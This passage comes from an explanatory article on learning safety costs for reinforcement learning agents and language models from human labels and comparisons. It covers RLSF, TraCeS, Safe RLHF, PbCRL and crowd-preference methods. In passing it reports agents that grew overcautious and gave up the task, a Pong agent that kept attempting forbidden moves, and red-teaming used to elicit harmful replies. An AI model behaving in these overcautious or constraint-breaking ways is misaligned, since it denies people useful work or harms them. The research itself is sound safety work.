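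Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. But more data helps only if the mix of trips changes, since 300 safe trips and 500 unsafe ones would still give 0.375. Twenty more safe trips through the corridor would raise the score to 0.5, enough for it to count as safe, but a robot that rates the corridor as unsafe is unlikely to make them. Chirra and colleagues describe this feedback loop. An agent avoids places whose cost it overestimates, so it never collects the labels that would correct the error, but it does visit places whose cost it underestimates. They suspect that this loop and forgetting made agents too cautious when the network trained only on recent labels.

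If every label is correct, the only mistake RLSF can make is to mark a safe step as unsafe. An unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe, so its score is 0 and RLSF always marks it unsafe. The learned cost of a policy is therefore never lower than its true cost, so if the learned cost is within the limit, the true cost is too.

This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and cover every state the agent might enter. If the owner overlooks the stairwell on 26 of the 50 trips, the stairwell scores $26/50 = 0.52$ and RLSF marks it safe. For a second stairwell that no labelled trip has passed, the formula gives $0/0$, and the network's score is a guess based on similar places. The proof also assumes that the network reproduces the best score for each step exactly.

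Chirra and colleagues tried raising the cost limit by a constant to offset the excess caution. This improved results in the one task where they tested it, but the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

### Asking only about new places

RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain at least a set number of new states. Cameras and sensors almost never produce exactly the same numbers twice, so RLSF first gives each state a short code, using a method called SimHash:

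$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}(A s)$$

Here $A$ is a matrix of random numbers, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each result. With 10 rows, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible codes. States whose vectors point in nearly the same direction usually share a code, and a state is new if no labelled trajectory has contained its code. More rows make finer distinctions and lead to more queries. But the code ignores the length of the vector. If distance and speed were the only measurements, a robot one metre from the stairs moving at one metre per second would have the same code as a robot two metres away moving at two metres per second.

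Novelty sampling takes less computation than measuring disagreement within an ensemble because it needs only one network. It also makes fewer queries over time, as the agent finds fewer new states. One comparison, averaged over only three runs, tested it against methods that picked trajectories either at random or where the network was least certain, and that either spread their queries evenly or made more of them early on. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, each covering one trajectory, and did better than every combination of these methods, which had a budget of 2,000. Among the alternatives, it was better to pick uncertain trajectories and to make more queries early on.

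However, novelty sampling doesn't recheck old mistakes. The corridor with 80 labels is no longer new, so the owner won't be asked to label another trip through it unless the robot also visits somewhere unfamiliar on the way. The same applies to a stairwell that the owner wrongly labelled safe.

### Results with a simulated evaluator

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks in which simulated bodies run, circle or push things under restrictions on position, speed or collisions. They compared it with two methods that imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones. In SIM, "good" means both safe and high in reward, while in SDM it means only safe, and reward is handled separately. Both methods had a label for every trajectory, several times as many labels as RLSF used. The table gives the return for four of the tasks, with the share of steps that broke the rule in brackets. In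 these four tasks, each RLSF label covered a whole trajectory of 500 or 1,000 steps.

| Task | True cost known (best run) | SIM | SDM | RLSF | Labels for RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 (0.4%) | 22.3 (35.2%) | 36.2 (11.4%) | 36.4 (1.9%) | 890 |
| Car Circle | 14.3 (0.8%) | 6.3 (4.5%) | 5.2 (6.2%) | 9.4 (0.5%) | 1,063 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 (0.4%) | 257 (0.0%) | 3,032 (59.4%) | 2,113 (0.1%) | 4,113 |
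| Walker2d | 2,947 (0.2%) | 993 (0.0%) | 2,196 (1.6%) | 2,783 (0.1%) | 4,170 |

In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body has to run without exceeding a speed limit, SIM stayed within the limit by barely moving, and SDM mostly exceeded it. Only RLSF ran well while staying within the limit. By Chirra and colleagues' count, RLSF earned about 80% of what PPO-Lagrangian earned in its best run with the true cost in seven of the 11 tasks. RLSF did worst on the two Push tasks, in which the agent has to move a block to a goal around obstacles, earning half of PPO-Lagrangian's return or less.

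The Push tasks, the similar Goal tasks and the driving tasks also needed a label for every step. In Goal and Push, the agent touches small obstacles so briefly that a long unsafe segment consists almost entirely of harmless steps. In the driving tasks, the untrained agent was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the network with no safe examples. In Point Goal, the evaluator saw 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which required nearly 8 million labels. At one label a second, that would take about 2,200 hours.

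The labels came from a script that read the true cost function, not from a person. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that experiments with people would be valuable.

The three driving tasks involved a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. RLSF was about as safe as an agent trained with the true cost, and far safer than one that only maximised reward. That reward already deducted 100 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, but the cost also covered speeding and driving too close to other cars. Part of the improvement over the reward-only agent must have come from this extra information, so the result only partly supports keeping the cost separate from the reward.

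### A new body for an old cost

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a learned cost can be reused with a different robot. They trained a cost network with Point, a very simple robot, and then used it to train Doggo, which is much harder to control, without asking for more labels. To make this possible, they gave the network only readings of the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and left out measurements of the robot's own body, such as its acceleration.

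In the Circle task, Doggo broke the rule on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost and 0.63% with the true cost, but its return was lower, at 2.00 compared with 2.69. In the Goal task, where the limit on average total cost was 40, Doggo's was 37.3 with the transferred cost and 40.9 with the true cost, and its return was 1.20 compared with 1.45. Doggo was therefore a little safer and less effective with the transferred cost, as one would expect from a cost that errs towards caution, though with three runs per condition the difference could be due to chance.

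A safety cost that ignores the robot's body can't represent dangers that depend on it. A stairwell is dangerous for a robot on wheels but may be an ordinary route for one with legs, and a low beam is a hazard only for a tall robot. The owner would need new labels for these dangers.

### Working out when a trip became unacceptable

RLSF assesses each step separately, but some limits apply to totals. An owner might accept a few seconds beside the stairs but object to a minute. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), first published in April 2025, handles such limits without being given the cost function or the limit. The evaluator judges whether a trip has been acceptable so far, and the method assumes that a trip that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable.

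A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trip, estimates the probability $P_t$ that the trip is still acceptable after step $t$. The cost of a step depends on how much it lowers that probability:

$$\tilde c_t = -\ln \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}$$

Suppose the probability starts at 1, is 0.98 after the corridor, drops to 0.49 at the stairwell and ends at 0.48. The three costs are about 0.02, 0.69 and 0.02, which add up to $-\ln 0.48 \approx 0.73$. The stairwell gets nearly all of the cost, whereas RLSF would have given the corridor and the stairwell the same cost.

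The designer chooses what share of trips should be acceptable, for example 90%, instead of setting a cost limit directly. The average total cost must then stay below $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. This is slightly stricter than requiring an average probability of 0.9. If half the trips have a probability of 1 and half have 0.8, the average probability is 0.9, but the average cost is 0.112, which is too high. The designer can be sure of the 90% only to the extent that the network's probabilities are right.

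Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. Its average cost was below the limit in every task, even with only 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. However, the averages were as high as 24.7, so many individual trajectories could have exceeded the limit. The published results don't report the share of acceptable trajectories, which the method is supposed to control.

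RLSF, which was given the safety limit, could run on eight of the tasks and stayed below the limit in seven. It was often far more cautious than necessary. With a four-legged runner, its safety cost was 5.8 against a limit of 25 and its reward was 2,221, while TraCeS had a cost of 19.5 and a reward of 2,885. But in Walker2d, RLSF had both a lower cost than TraCeS (0.3 against 24.1) and a higher reward (2,798 against 2,211), though it used more than twice as many labelled trajectories.

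The "trajectory-level" labels in the main experiments were more frequent than one per trajectory. The evaluator gave a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step trajectory had 50 verdicts. With only one verdict at the end of each trajectory and 5,000 trajectories, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, reaching 50.8 in HalfCheetah. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the average cost was 33.9 for a one-legged hopping robot, which was above the limit, but stayed below the limit in the other three tasks tested.

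Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a human annotator, who judged whether the HalfCheetah body fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled trajectories per run, it stayed upright in 66.7% of tests with TraCeS and 50.0% with RLSF. This is weak evidence that TraCeS is better, because each method had only three runs and the TraCeS results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The study does show that a person can supply this kind of label.

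### Blame from recordings alone

RLSF and TraCeS can both ask for more labels as the agent learns. If the owner has only old recordings, some of which end when somebody pressed the emergency stop, the agent must learn from those alone. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict, from the trip so far, whether it will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, and a correction on the last step makes the total match the actual outcome.

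Suppose the predictions on a stopped trip are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The first three steps have costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The last has a cost of 0.2 plus a correction of 0.1, for a total of 1 over the trip. On a trip that ends safely, the total must be 0, so negative costs after the robot passes the stairwell cancel any positive costs from approaching it.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the best policy under a cost limit stays the same however poor the predictions are, because the totals don't change. Predicting costs earlier still helps in practice, because an algorithm learns more easily from a warning several steps before the stop than from a single signal at the end. But the proof uses undiscounted totals. With a discount factor below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more.

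Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes each of simulated highway driving and a simulated robot arm, with a program pressing stop. They report that their method reduced violations roughly fivefold without a statistically significant loss of return. In the driving task, it was also more robust than the alternatives to moving the stop by up to 15 steps or reversing 20% of the labels. They acknowledge that the network learns what tends to come before a stop, which isn't always what causes it. If the delivery robot always beeps before it turns towards the stairs, the network may partly attribute the stop to the beep.

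Two methods by the same research group need even less from the evaluator, who only has to pick out some bad trajectories. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 of these and 200 unlabelled trajectories, some good and some bad. It trains a network to assign a cost to each step, so that a random group of bad trajectories has a higher average cost than a random group of unlabelled ones. Comparing groups is more reliable than comparing single trajectories because an unlabelled group is more likely to include a good one. If a fifth of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a group of 16 contains at least one good trajectory 97% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{16}$), compared with 20% for a single trajectory. The agent then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving most weight to those with a low learned cost. Across six simulated tasks, the median safety result was 3.7 times better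 than the best competitor's, although in one task a competing method was safer.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow the unlabelled trajectories to range from harmless to very dangerous, and directly limit the policy's learned cost while it imitates them. They report a policy nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competitor's. Both methods can do without a reward function only because they assume that all the trajectories show the task done well.

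## Learning the safety cost from comparisons

If the delivery robot scrapes a door frame on one trip and falls down the stairs on another, its owner will probably label both trips "unsafe". These labels don't show that the fall was far worse. The owner can supply that information by comparing the trips and choosing the more dangerous one. Li and colleagues consider comparisons easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because the agent supplies the options and the person only has to choose.

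### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a formula that connects the costs of two trajectories to a person's answer. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the total learned cost of trajectory $\tau$, the model gives the probability that a person will call $\tau_1$ more dangerous than $\tau_2$:

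$$P(\tau_1 \text{ more dangerous}) = \frac{e^{\hat C(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat C(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat C(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_1) - \hat C(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options, $\beta = 1$ and cost in place of reward. The probability is 0.5 when the two trips have equal cost, 0.88 when their costs differ by 2, and 0.993 when they differ by 5.

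A neural network assigns a cost to each step, and training adjusts it so that the answers people actually gave become more probable. If $\tau^+$ is the trajectory the person found more dangerous and $\tau^-$ is the other one, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau^+) - \hat C(\tau^-)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives the scrape a cost of 1 and the fall a cost of 3. The loss is 0.13 if the owner says the fall was worse, and 2.13 if the owner says the scrape was worse.

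The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two trips' costs, so adding 100 to the cost of every trip would leave them unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show which trips are acceptable. For example, an owner who says which of two careful trips is riskier hasn't called either of them unsafe.

A "safe" or "unsafe" label can fill this gap. Imagine a trajectory $\tau_0$ that lies exactly at the limit of what the owner would accept, and fix its cost at zero. Calling a trip unsafe then means calling it more dangerous than $\tau_0$, so the same model applies:

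$$P(\tau \text{ unsafe}) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \hat C(\tau_0)\big) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)\big) \qquad\qquad P(\tau \text{ safe}) = \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{\text{unsafe}} \ln \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)\big) \; - \sum_{\text{safe}} \ln \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)$$

Nobody has to find or describe $\tau_0$. The scrape, with a cost of 1, has a 73% probability of being unsafe, and the fall, with a cost of 3, has a 95% probability. Training on both losses moves the costs of safe trips below zero and the costs of unsafe trips above it, while the comparisons order the trips within each group.

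### Helpful and harmless responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this combination to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the language model learns to write responses with high reward. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so each episode has one step.

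Someone who has to say which of two responses is better overall must weigh helpfulness against harm. In Dai and colleagues' example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The safer response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one gives a complete and well-organised answer.

Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model with the two losses above. The language model learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

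Crowdworkers gave more consistent answers when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers checked a tenth of the answers and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful responses and added the prompts that worked to the training data. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and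 80% on harmlessness.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the model was weak even for its time and the experiment covered only single responses, not conversations. The comparisons between training methods are more useful today. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights for cost against reward, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training. Safety labels alone weren't enough either, since harmlessness improved much less when the cost was the output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier.

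Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which would meet the limit without that constant even though one response in ten is harmful.

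### Testing the model before release

Safe RLHF also offers no assurance that the average cost will stay below the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards. During training, they apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. After training, they test the language model on $n$ prompts that they had set aside, and calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

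$$U = \bar C + t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the risk of error the developer accepts. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and a 10% risk of error, the second term is about 0.10. A language model with an average cost of −0.20 passes the test, because its upper bound is −0.10. One with an average of −0.05 meets Safe RLHF's limit but fails this test, because its upper bound is +0.05. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

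Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm has at most a 10% chance, or whatever risk the developer chose, of returning a model that exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful if some users are trying to get around the safeguards.

The guarantee also covers only the learned cost. If the cost model misses a type of harm, the safety test will miss it too. Chittepu and colleagues made this problem worse by training their cost model on comparisons alone, without the loss for safety labels. This training does not tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, so an average cost below zero is weak evidence that most responses are harmless.

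In 30 runs on a small language model, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4% of the time. Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one run for each. Both methods met the three loosest limits, but only the new method met the two strictest. GPT-4 then compared responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

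Researchers have since changed other parts of Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that process images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of one that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates a response, without changing the model's weights. The paper also describes RAD, another 2026 method from Chittepu's group, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

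### The right order and the wrong average

A cost model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot makes five trips, and its owner accepts an average cost of up to 25:

| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Trip 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 170 | 40 |
| Learned cost | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

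The learned costs correctly rank the trips and place the first four within 25 and the fifth above it. But they average 20, while the true costs average 40, so the robot appears to meet the limit when it doesn't. Chittepu and colleagues' safety test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because more trips of the same kind would only confirm the learned average of 20.

Li and colleagues argue that this problem is common because true safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few trajectories have far higher costs than the rest. Accidents tend to lead to further accidents. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next few seconds. The plain Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, which underestimates the average.

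The formula helps explain why. The learned costs of trips 4 and 5 differ by 5, so the model already gives a 99.3% probability that a person will call trip 5 more dangerous. Widening the gap to its true size of 155 would reduce the loss on that comparison by only 0.007. Training therefore barely changes the gap once the order is clear.

### Adding a dead zone

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), changes the loss for unsafe trajectories:

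$$L_{\text{safe}}^{\text{DZ}} = -\sum_{\text{safe}} \ln \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big) \; - \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \ln \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big)$$

Safe trajectories should still have costs below zero, but unsafe ones should now have costs above $\delta$. The range between zero and $\delta$ is the dead zone. Suppose $\delta = 1$ and an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 1. The plain loss gives it a 73% probability of being unsafe, while the new loss gives it only 50%. Training with the new loss therefore pushes the cost up almost twice as hard, with a slope of 0.50 instead of 0.27.

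Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and after the same number of training steps, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The learned costs therefore have a heavier upper tail, but the proof doesn't show that this tail matches the true one. An unsafe label is the same whether the true cost is 30 or 170, so the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories without any information about which were catastrophic.

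The complete loss has a third term:

$$L = L_{\text{pair}} + L_{\text{safe}}^{\text{DZ}} - \zeta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{H}$$

The variance $\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)$ measures how widely the learned costs are spread, and the entropy $H$ measures how mixed the comparison answers are. The extra term, weighted by $\zeta$, encourages the network to spread out its costs, because a policy learns slowly when all its options appear to have similar costs. The weight has to be small. In Goal, a simulated task in which a robot has to reach a series of targets while avoiding obstacles, the return was 20.7 without the term, 23.4 with $\zeta = 0.001$, and 6.5 with $\zeta = 0.01$. The cost was almost the same in the first two cases.

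The size of the dead zone, $\delta$, matters too. In Goal, where the cost limit was 20, the true cost was 28.1 without a dead zone, 27.5 with $\delta = 0.1$, 18.5 with $\delta = 1$ and 16.5 with $\delta = 2$. PbCRL starts with a fixed $\delta$ and adjusts it while the policy is learning, to bring the share of trajectories with a learned cost above zero closer to the share that the evaluator labels unsafe.

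This adjustment can correct a model that predicts too few unsafe trips, but not one that predicts the right number and underestimates how bad they are. In the five-trip example, one trip in five is unsafe under both the learned and the true costs. The adjustment would therefore leave $\delta$ unchanged, even though the average learned cost is half the average true cost.

### Safer results from a similar accuracy

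Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, the method from Chirra and colleagues that gives every step its segment's label, and with a plain Bradley–Terry method adapted from Safe RLHF. The table shows average results over five runs for Goal and for Button, a harder task with moving obstacles:

| Method | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Button: cost (limit 40) | Button: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
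| True cost known | 20.7 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 9.0 |
| PbCRL | 18.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 8.7 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 27.0 | 24.3 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| RLSF | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | −2.0 |

PbCRL came close to the agent that knew the true cost. The plain Bradley–Terry agent exceeded both limits, although it was almost exactly at the limit in Goal according to its own cost model (a learned cost of 0.12 against a limit of zero). Checking the cost model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because in Button the plain model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82% against 80%) even though its agent was much less safe.

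The plain method did work in Walker2d, a running task with a speed limit, where it stayed just within the cost limit and earned a higher return than PbCRL (2,807 against 2,659). Speeding may be less likely than a collision to set off a chain of further violations.

The comparison with RLSF is less fair than the table suggests. Every method had a budget of 20,000 queries, and Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results to learning from labels that cover long stretches of behaviour. Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step in their own tests of RLSF on Goal, and a limit of 40 instead of 20 when they transferred a learned cost to a new robot. In Li and colleagues' test, RLSF's average learned cost was still about 90 at the end of training. The agent had therefore never met the limit according to its own cost model, and it kept sacrificing the task to reduce costs that mostly did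 not exist. RLSF did have the advantage of being given the true limit, which PbCRL had to infer from the labels.

A program answered all the queries in the robot and driving tasks. If each query covers one pair of trajectories, a person taking a minute per query would need about 333 hours to answer 20,000. PbCRL's first 18,000 queries come before the policy starts to learn, so several people could share that work. However, those queries were about trajectories from an agent trained with the true cost. Nobody would have such an agent in a setting where only a human knows what is dangerous, and trajectories from a worse agent might be less informative.

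Li and colleagues acknowledge that PbCRL assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies. They tested this by corrupting some of the labels and measuring how far the learned costs in Goal were from the true ones (lower is better):

| Wrong labels | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

PbCRL's advantage shrank as the error rate increased and disappeared at an error rate of 30%. These errors were random, not systematic like those of an owner who never notices a certain stairwell.

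Li and colleagues also tested PbCRL on a small language model, using comparisons that Dai and colleagues had collected from people. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. PbCRL's responses won 82.1% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 80.7% for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF's won 76.5% and 79.4%. Responses from a model trained only for helpfulness still won 60.7% of the comparisons for harmlessness. The two aims therefore conflict less in this data than speed and safety do for a robot, so the result is only weak evidence that PbCRL can handle a real conflict between them in language.

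### Different goals and shared safety standards

All of these methods need separate answers about safety. Many existing comparison datasets record only which behaviour someone preferred overall, and the people who supplied the comparisons may have had different goals while all wanting to avoid the same dangers. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) ask whether an agent can learn the shared safety standard from such data and apply it to a new task.

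They divide each person's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{share}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} -K & \text{if the step is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ stands for the person's goals, which the agent can't observe. Suppose a trip has $L$ steps and the personal part of the reward is between $-M$ and $M$ at each step. A safe trip is worth at least $-LM$, and an unsafe one is worth at most $LM - K$, where $K$ is the safety penalty. If $K > 2LM$, everyone prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one. For an eight-step trip with $M = 1$, the penalty has to be more than 16. Lin and Brown prove that, under this condition, a single Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank all safe behaviour above all unsafe behaviour, whatever mixture of people supplied the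 comparisons.

The condition requires a large penalty for long trips. Most of Lin and Brown's experiments used 64-step clips, and in their Run task the personal reward can reach 1 per step, so the penalty would need to be above 128. They set it to 10 because higher values interfered with exploration, so the theorem doesn't cover that experiment, although the learned rewards were higher for the safe trajectories than for the unsafe ones.

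The reward model also learns the personal preferences of whoever supplied the most data. When people disagree, a Bradley–Terry model trained on all their answers ranks options by their average win rate against the others. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who rank a fast corridor first, the reception route second and the stairwell last. The other 20% come from people who rank reception first, the corridor second and the stairwell last. The corridor then wins an average of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$ of its two comparisons, reception wins 1.2 and the stairwell wins none, so the model's ranking matches the majority's.

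Lin and Brown give a general condition for this. If there are $|\mathcal{T}|$ possible trajectories, the model's ranking will match one group's exactly if that group's share of the data, $p$, is large enough:

$$p > \frac{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}{N_{\min} + |\mathcal{T}|}$$

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between any two that people disagree about. In the example, the group ranks nothing between the corridor and reception, so $N_{\min} = 0$ and any share above two-thirds is enough. The two-thirds threshold covers the worst case, and in this example any share above a half would be enough.

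Now suppose the building's manager wants parcels to go through reception. The manager writes a reward for that task and adds the learned reward to keep the robot away from the stairwell. But the learned reward also favours the corridor over reception, although the two routes are equally safe. Increasing the weight on the learned reward strengthens the robot's incentive to use the corridor, while reducing it weakens the incentive to avoid the stairwell.

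### Combining skills instead of rewards

In Lin and Brown's method, the agent combines learned behaviours, so nobody has to choose a weight. A neural network first compresses a set of one person's comparisons into a short code that represents that person's goals. The method then learns a policy, or skill, for each code. One skill might take the robot quickly down the corridor and another towards reception, but both should avoid the stairwell because everyone's comparisons favoured avoiding it. For a new task, the skills stay fixed, and the agent learns only which one to use at each step to earn the most task reward. Switching between skills cannot produce an unsafe action if none of the skills ever takes one.

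Lin and Brown tested two versions on six simulated tasks. One learns a reward model for each code and then trains the skills on recorded behaviour, while the other learns the skills directly from the comparisons. In the table, a task score of 1 equals the score of an agent that knows the true safety reward, and a safety cost of 1 equals the cost of an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task score | Safety cost |
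|---|---|---|
| True safety reward known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward and reward from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the unsafe behaviour and lowered the task score by less than a tenth. Its advantage over combining rewards was larger when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over ten different weights, the combined reward's task score fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Neither figure changed by more than 0.02 for either version of the skills method. But combining skills wasn't always safer. In Reach, where the agent must navigate between randomly placed hazards,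 the skills learned through a reward model had a safety cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the equally weighted rewards.

The safety argument also fails when the limit applies to the total cost. Lin and Brown give an example with two skills and a limit of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 on the first step, and the other incurs a cost of 1 on the second. Each is acceptable on its own, but an agent that uses the first skill and then switches to the second incurs a total cost of 2. Making the agent keep to one skill for longer reduces this risk but leaves it with fewer ways to do the task.

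The method also needs to know which answers came from the same person. With fewer comparisons in each set, the agents behaved less safely, apparently because the network learned to distinguish individual comparisons instead of people's goals. Randomly reversing answers also made the agents less safe but hardly affected their task scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores could miss the drop in safety.

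Lin and Brown also ran a very simple language test in which an agent chose between two responses about pets. An agent that considered only the task reward chose a harmful response 24% of the time. The skills method never did, but it scored 0.75 on the task instead of 0.95. Programs generated the preferences in this test and in all the robot tasks. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people's answers may not reflect such a clear shared standard, and that a larger crowd is more likely to include people who don't follow it.

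The agent that learned from safety-only comparisons did at least as well on average as the skills method, and its training was much simpler. A designer who hasn't collected data yet should therefore probably ask people about safety separately, as Dai and colleagues did. The skills method is more useful when the comparisons already exist and nobody can ask people why they preferred one trip to another.

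## Using the learned model to keep the agent out of unsafe states

The delivery robot now has a model that predicts which actions its owner would call good or dangerous, but it still has to choose a route. Its designer can subtract points for danger, limit the average danger, have the robot plan its moves in a simulator, or let another program veto its actions. With the same learned model, the robot can behave very differently at the stairwell depending on which method the designer chooses.

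### A penalty for danger

With a penalty, the designer subtracts points from the reward when the model predicts danger, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the total. If a fall costs $F$ points on top of the failed delivery, the short route is worth:

$$0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-2 - F) = 5.2 - 0.1F$$

The long route is worth 2, so it becomes the better choice only when $F$ is above 32.

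That threshold applies only to this stairwell. If the robot fell on one trip in 100 instead of one in ten, the short route would be worth $5.92 - 0.01F$, and the penalty would have to exceed 392. A penalty of 100 would keep the robot away from the more dangerous stairwell and send it past the safer one. Some owners would be happy with that, but an owner who would never accept a fall can't express this with a fixed penalty, because the robot will still take the risk if a fall is unlikely enough.

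A very large penalty causes other problems. Suppose the model gives a harmless doormat a 1% chance of being dangerous. With a penalty of 10,000, the expected penalty for crossing it is 100 points, ten times the reward for a delivery. Large penalties can also disrupt training. In their cliff-edge arenas, Rahtz and colleagues gave the comparison agent, R2D2, 1 point for each apple and tried deducting 5 or 10 for a fall. Training didn't converge with either penalty, so they deducted only 1.

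An agent that has learned to avoid a penalty may still incur it later. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents to play Atari games in which certain events counted as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent never completely stopped moving the paddle there, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a whole game.

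The researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of how bad the zone is. In a trained agent, the probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games while it was still learning. When the researchers stopped the learning and had the agent always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped.

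### A limit on the average

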